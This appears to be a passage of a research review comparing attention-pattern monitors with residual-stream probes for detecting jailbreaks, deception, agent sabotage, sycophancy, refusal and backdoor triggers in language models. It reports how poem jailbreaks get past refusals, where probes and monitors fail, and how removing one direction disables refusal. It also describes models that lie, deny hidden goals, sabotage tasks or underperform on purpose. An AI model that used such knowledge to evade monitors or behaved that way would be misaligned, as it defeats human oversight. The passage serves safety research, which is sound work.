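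In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) avoid that problem by measuring attention to a fixed system prompt. They run each user's prompt through Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and give a classifier the last layer's attention from the first generated token to every system-prompt token. With the threshold set so that over 99% of alarms were correct, the classifier's F1 score was 0.86 on both known and newly generated jailbreaks. Among classifiers using text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning), the highest scores were 0.85 on the known jailbreaks and 0.74 on the new ones.

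The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary questions, such as one about an actress's age, while jailbreaks are often long and elaborate. A longer prompt leaves less attention for the system prompt, so the classifier may have learned to recognise long prompts.

### Poems that get past refusals

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests in prose with poems making the same requests, rather than comparing jailbreaks with ordinary questions. They tested Qwen3-14B on 1,197 prose requests and about as many poems. The model gave unsafe replies to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the poems.

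They reduced the attention patterns from the first 50 generated tokens to 72 numbers per prompt. At each step and layer, they kept the largest weight that any of the 40 heads gave to each prompt token. They then averaged these weights for each combination of three stages of the reply, four groups of layers and six groups of prompt tokens (figurative language, harmful content, scene-setting, technical terms, function words and punctuation).

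| What a logistic regression predicted | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe reply, prose only | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe reply, poems only | 0.658 | 0.722 |

The attention features separated poems from prose almost perfectly but only weakly predicted whether the jailbreak would work. More flexible classifiers did no better. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model's safety-relevant computation probably involves the MLP layers and the residual stream. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that steering refusal works mostly through values rather than attention patterns.

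Both results may partly reflect how the features were built. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and a head that spreads its attention over more tokens gives each of them less, so the average weights could distinguish poems from prose by length alone. The weak result on safety may be an underestimate, because taking the maximum over heads hides which head attended where, and one of the four groups of layers covers 33 of the model's 40 layers. Attention Tracker did much better with three selected heads than with all of them, and the classifier for obedience in *BASIS* used hundreds of heads separately.

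Hu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks gradually reduce attention to the unsafe part of the prompt. They measured this at the first generated token, as the prompt gradually changed and the attack improved. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite this finding but describe the reduction as happening while the model generates its reply.

None of these three jailbreak studies trained a residual-stream probe on the same prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks change attention in consistent, localised ways, but that "attention alone does not encode semantic content". Its detector uses hidden states and the outputs of attention layers, so it isn't attention-only. It therefore remains unclear how much a jailbreak monitor loses by reading only the attention patterns.

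## Deception, refusal and hidden triggers

Suppose an AI agent has deleted a customer's file, and the customer asks whether it did. To answer truthfully, the agent has to read the question and the log entry recording the deletion, and it may have to read both to lie as well. Its attention heads could then attend to the same tokens in both cases, with value vectors and MLP layers determining whether it answers "yes" or "no".

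That is the basic reason to expect deception to be hard to detect from attention, and it applies to other internal states too. For example, a model might infer from an odd file name that someone is testing it. An attention-only monitor could detect attention to the file name, but a model that read the name without making that inference might attend to it just as much.

The argument is incomplete, because a state in the residual stream also feeds into the queries and keys of later heads. If that state represents a plan to lie, later heads may attend to different material, such as what the customer already knows, or stop attending to the log. The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a judgement about whether a statement fits can affect attention directly. So the argument gives more reason to expect a weak signal than no signal, and experiments would have to measure how weak it is.

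### Predicting a decision to deceive

One study, *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), has compared the two inputs on the same deception data. It put four reasoning models in five situations where lying would benefit them, without telling them to lie. In one, a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the product that is worst for the client. In another, a card player announces which cards it has laid face down.

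They then looked for the sentence at which a model commits itself. After sentence $k$ of the model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and recorded the share $p_k$ that ended in deception. A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment if

$$p_k - p_{k-1} > 0.3.$$

If 10 of 50 continuations started just before a sentence end in a lie, and 30 of 50 started just after it do, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the sentence qualifies.

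Classifiers trained on four situations had to pick out these sentences in the fifth. The table gives their AUROCs. The Llama and Qwen models are versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Input | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the latest sentence | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.482 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.645 |
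| Attention features | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.673 |
| Attention and compressed residual stream | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.708 |

Attention and the residual stream were roughly tied, as in the better comparisons for wrong answers. Attention did better on three of the four models, but the gap is well outside the standard errors only on Qwen-14B, where attention led, and Llama-8B, where the residual stream led. Combining the inputs helped on three models, so each probably contains information the other lacks.

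Both inputs were limited. The residual-stream classifier used only the last layer, and the attention features were means, spreads and extremes over all heads, which lose the information about individual heads. Giving each head its own weight made a large difference in detecting wrong answers and injections, and it might here too.

This study includes a text-only baseline, which most work on wrong answers lacks, and the baseline scored close to chance. Position might still account for part of the signal, because deceptive commitments came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, and attention weights depend on how much text comes before.

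The features may also mark decisions in general. Separate classifiers for commitments to honesty did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.660 to 0.711 using attention. The most useful features measured how strongly the model attended to its current sentence compared with earlier text, and how abruptly that balance changed.

The indirect trace therefore seems to exist, but a detector with an AUROC around 0.7 would raise far too many false alarms to be used on its own.

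### Residual-stream probes for deception and sabotage

Probes on the residual stream have been tested on deception for longer, and they score much higher. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a linear probe on the last token of each argument. Accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% on those with 7 billion or more. It exceeded 90% on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

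They also removed the direction the probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no new probe worked. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the largest, so these models evidently encode deception along more than one direction. But Boxo and colleagues warn that asking a model for a wrong argument may not produce true deception, and that their explicit prompts heavily influenced the results.

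*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) collects 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false. Most come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The paper's probes read six layers of the residual stream. One of them, the axial probe, is a small transformer that uses its own attention, not the monitored model's, across tokens and layers.

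To test the probes on sabotage, they gave agents an ordinary job and a secret side task. After each of an agent's actions, they added a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

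The difference is larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes were still improving with more training data when the data ran out.

Some of the lies in the study were impossible to identify from the text, because denying a real goal looks like denying an absent one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this last model might not believe it had the goal in that context.

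A much simpler method, asking the model whether it told the truth and comparing the probabilities of the two replies, did about as well on these denials, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the axial probe. So for hidden goals, the probe's score shows that the information is available inside the model, but not that one needs a probe to get it.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

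In that test, the agent that falsified its claims was Gemini, but the probe read the residual stream of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcript. The probe could therefore only detect information GLM extracted from the text, not Gemini's intention.

### Deception, or the prompt that induced it

Most deception probes are trained on pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for lies. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes this way on Llama-3.1-8B. The two prompts in each pair contained the same unfinished fact after different system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. The probes used only the tokens of the fact, but attention had already carried information from the system prompt into those tokens.

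The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on new scenarios where, again, only the system prompt differed and the answers were identical. On role-playing scenarios with a shared prompt and different answers, the best score was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their model's size partly explains the lower score, since a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios. Even so, a probe can score almost perfectly on the first test by detecting that the model was told to deceive, whether or not the answer is a lie.

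Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a game. The prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Like the agent with the deleted file, the model needs the same token for both answers. Write $t$ for the true digit and $a$ for the answer the game prescribes:

$$a=t \text{ with an ally},\qquad a=1-t \text{ with a rival}.$$

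In conversations with allies, the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so a probe trained only on these conversations could have learned either one. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to exactly 1. A probe that has learned the prescribed answer will therefore score very poorly there as a truth detector.

That happened on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained with rewards to lie to rivals every time. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for truth, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors. A linear probe could therefore still recover the truth, and the low first score did not show that the model had hidden or erased it. But because the digit is in the prompt, the second probe may only have read a stored copy of it, so the result is weak evidence about what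 the model believed.

Lies that a model has been trained to tell are also hard to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to conceal something. For detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5) was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted models, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the 13 trained models, so the drop is due at least as much to the earlier probes and their training data as to a lack of information in the residual stream.

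Cooney and colleagues also question the labels in earlier tests. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other color, and they found little evidence of such a belief in most of the trained models used in those tests. A probe that doesn't flag one of these models as lying could therefore be right.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether probes follow the prompt by having models answer as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes separated true answers from false ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true.

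| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The last row is their own probe. In some of its training data, the true answer disobeys an instruction, so the probe can't succeed by treating obedience as honesty, which is roughly what most earlier probes did. On a test where the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one didn't, all but one of them scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked answers in the wrong order elsewhere.

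So a good part, but not all, of many published scores reflects the prompt. The sabotage tests counted the steps before an agent turned to its side task as innocent, although the agent already had the secret instruction. That limits how much a probe could gain by recognising the instruction.

An attention-only monitor would be at least as exposed to this problem. A system prompt that orders a lie adds text that heads can attend to, and it changes the softmax in every later row. Merrill and Srivastava's models had an incentive to lie but no order to do so, so their modest scores are more informative about attention than a near-perfect score on prompted lies would be.

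### Sycophancy and high stakes

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, looks easier to detect from attention patterns. If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and the model repeats the 5, some attention head has probably attended to the user's 5. But the model would copy the number in the same way if the user were right.

Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probe, which reads the residual stream, may have this very weakness. It reached 0.976 on the kinds of question it had trained on and 0.879 on arithmetic. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the honest replies in the training data. If the arithmetic set has the same mix, a detector that recognised only agreement would beat the 71% of honest replies that disagree and tie with the rest:

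$$0.71 + \tfrac12 \times 0.29 = 0.855.$$

The probe's margin over simple agreement could then be as small as 0.024. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they didn't check for this shortcut. An attention-only monitor that detected copying perfectly would also score 0.855, even with no information about whether the user was right.

The same study trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as one about a dam at risk of failing. The probes scored up to 0.996 on synthetic requests and 0.774 on real conversations. The evidence that a conversation is high-stakes is spread over the whole text, so there's no obvious token for a head to attend to.

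### Refusal and the heads that support it

Refusal has the best-known residual-stream direction of all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged the vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones and took the difference. With $\hat r$ for that difference scaled to length 1, they removed the direction from every residual-stream vector:

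$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Removing a single direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

Cheng and colleagues found that steering with such a direction works mostly through values, which strongly supports the argument that some states bypass attention patterns. But their vector came from outside the model, and a model that refuses without steering may leave more of a trace in those patterns.

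Individual heads also matter to refusal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) that disabling a single head made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 16 times as many harmful queries. This result alone doesn't show that a monitor should watch that head's attention.

A head may be necessary for refusal even if its attention pattern doesn't show whether the model will refuse. Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its attention on the last word of the user's request, where earlier MLP layers have written "harmful" or "harmless", and copies that label to the start of the reply. Without the head, the model can't refuse. But the head's pattern is the same whether the user asks for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe, so a monitor reading only the pattern would do no better than guessing. Showing that the pattern is informative requires comparing it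 between requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

Studies of heads and lying have the same limit. They change heads' outputs, which combine the attention pattern with the values, so either could be responsible for the effect. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) sets heads' outputs to zero and finds that a few heads in layers 13 and 15 matter greatly to a model's ability to lie. Merrill and Srivastava replaced the outputs of selected heads, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total, with outputs from an honest continuation. In the card game they had used to choose the heads, the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence fell by 45.5% to 75.4%, and replacing the same heads' outputs also worked in the other situations.

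A signal that detects a behaviour well also doesn't necessarily have much control over it. Galeone and colleagues found this for invented entities, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for deception.

The study of harmful poems provides the closest evidence on whether attention shows that a refusal is coming. In that study, attention features only weakly predicted whether a reply would be safe. Those features started at the reply's first words, which often reveal a refusal to a reader.

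### Hidden triggers

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a trigger, such as a rare word, appears, and then do what an attacker trained it to do. Backdoors should be easier to detect from attention patterns than deception is, because a trigger usually appears at a particular place in the text, and information from that place has to reach the reply.

A model may be able to recognise a trigger without attention. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that early MLP layers, together with the initial token vectors, mattered most to the backdoors they studied. An MLP layer could respond to a rare word at the word's own position, and attention heads would then only have to carry the result to later positions.

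*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides good evidence that a small set of heads in backdoored models put much more weight on trigger tokens than on other tokens. The attention patterns look normal on inputs without the trigger, so a monitor could detect the backdoor only when someone used it.

Many newer triggers are a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style of writing, with no single token to attract attention. Jin, Li and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on knowing the trigger (*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, 2025). They compared every pair of heads by the cosine similarity of their attention from the reply to the prompt. The table gives the 99th percentile of these similarities for Llama-2 with three backdoors.

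| Backdoor | Clean input | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues think the heads become alike because they all turn to the trigger, which is the simplest cue to the answer. Attention sinks could produce the same figures. Take two heads that each put 0.95 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.05 on different words. Their similarity is

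$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.997,$$

although they agree on nothing except the sink. A model reciting a response it learned for the trigger may need little from the prompt, so more of its heads could be idle. If that is the reason, a stock reply to an innocent question might set off the same alarm. Leaving out the first token would be an easy check.

The study also doesn't report how often similarity would catch a triggered input or wrongly flag a clean one. Its main results are about repairing the model. Adjusting the suspicious heads and training the model further cut one attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 96.6% to 11.4%.

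MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a residual-stream direction built from a single yes-or-no question could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This kind of probe isn't a general lie detector. Von Klinski and colleagues built a similar one from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and it scored 0.549 on their characters' answers and 0.325 when the prompts matched.

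Probes for disbelief may miss some backdoors. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. Low reported belief was usually a good sign of deception, but some backdoored models reported high belief in the false answers their triggers produced. If those reports are accurate, these models have no disbelief for a probe to detect.

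A dormant backdoor is also hard to detect with residual-stream probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. Their probe identified the model's false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.75 for free-tier users, with whom the model behaved as if it had no such goal.

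### The evidence by behaviour

The figures below are AUROCs unless the table says otherwise. They come from different models and tests, so only those in the last column can be compared directly. An empty cell means that none of these studies provides that evidence.

| Behaviour | Attention patterns | Residual stream | Same-data comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to deception while reasoning | 0.64–0.73 | 0.65–0.71 | Attention ahead on three of four models (Merrill and Srivastava) |
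| Sabotage by agents | | 0.98–0.99 (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | |
| Denying a hidden goal | | 0.63–0.997 (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | |
| Sycophancy, new subject | | 0.88 (Bajwa and Poesio) | |
| High-stakes conversations, real ones | | 0.77 (Bajwa and Poesio) | |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.71–0.72 for safe or unsafe replies | One direction largely controls refusal | |
| Hidden triggers | Heads attend to the trigger or become alike (Jin and colleagues) | A simple probe detects coming misbehaviour | |
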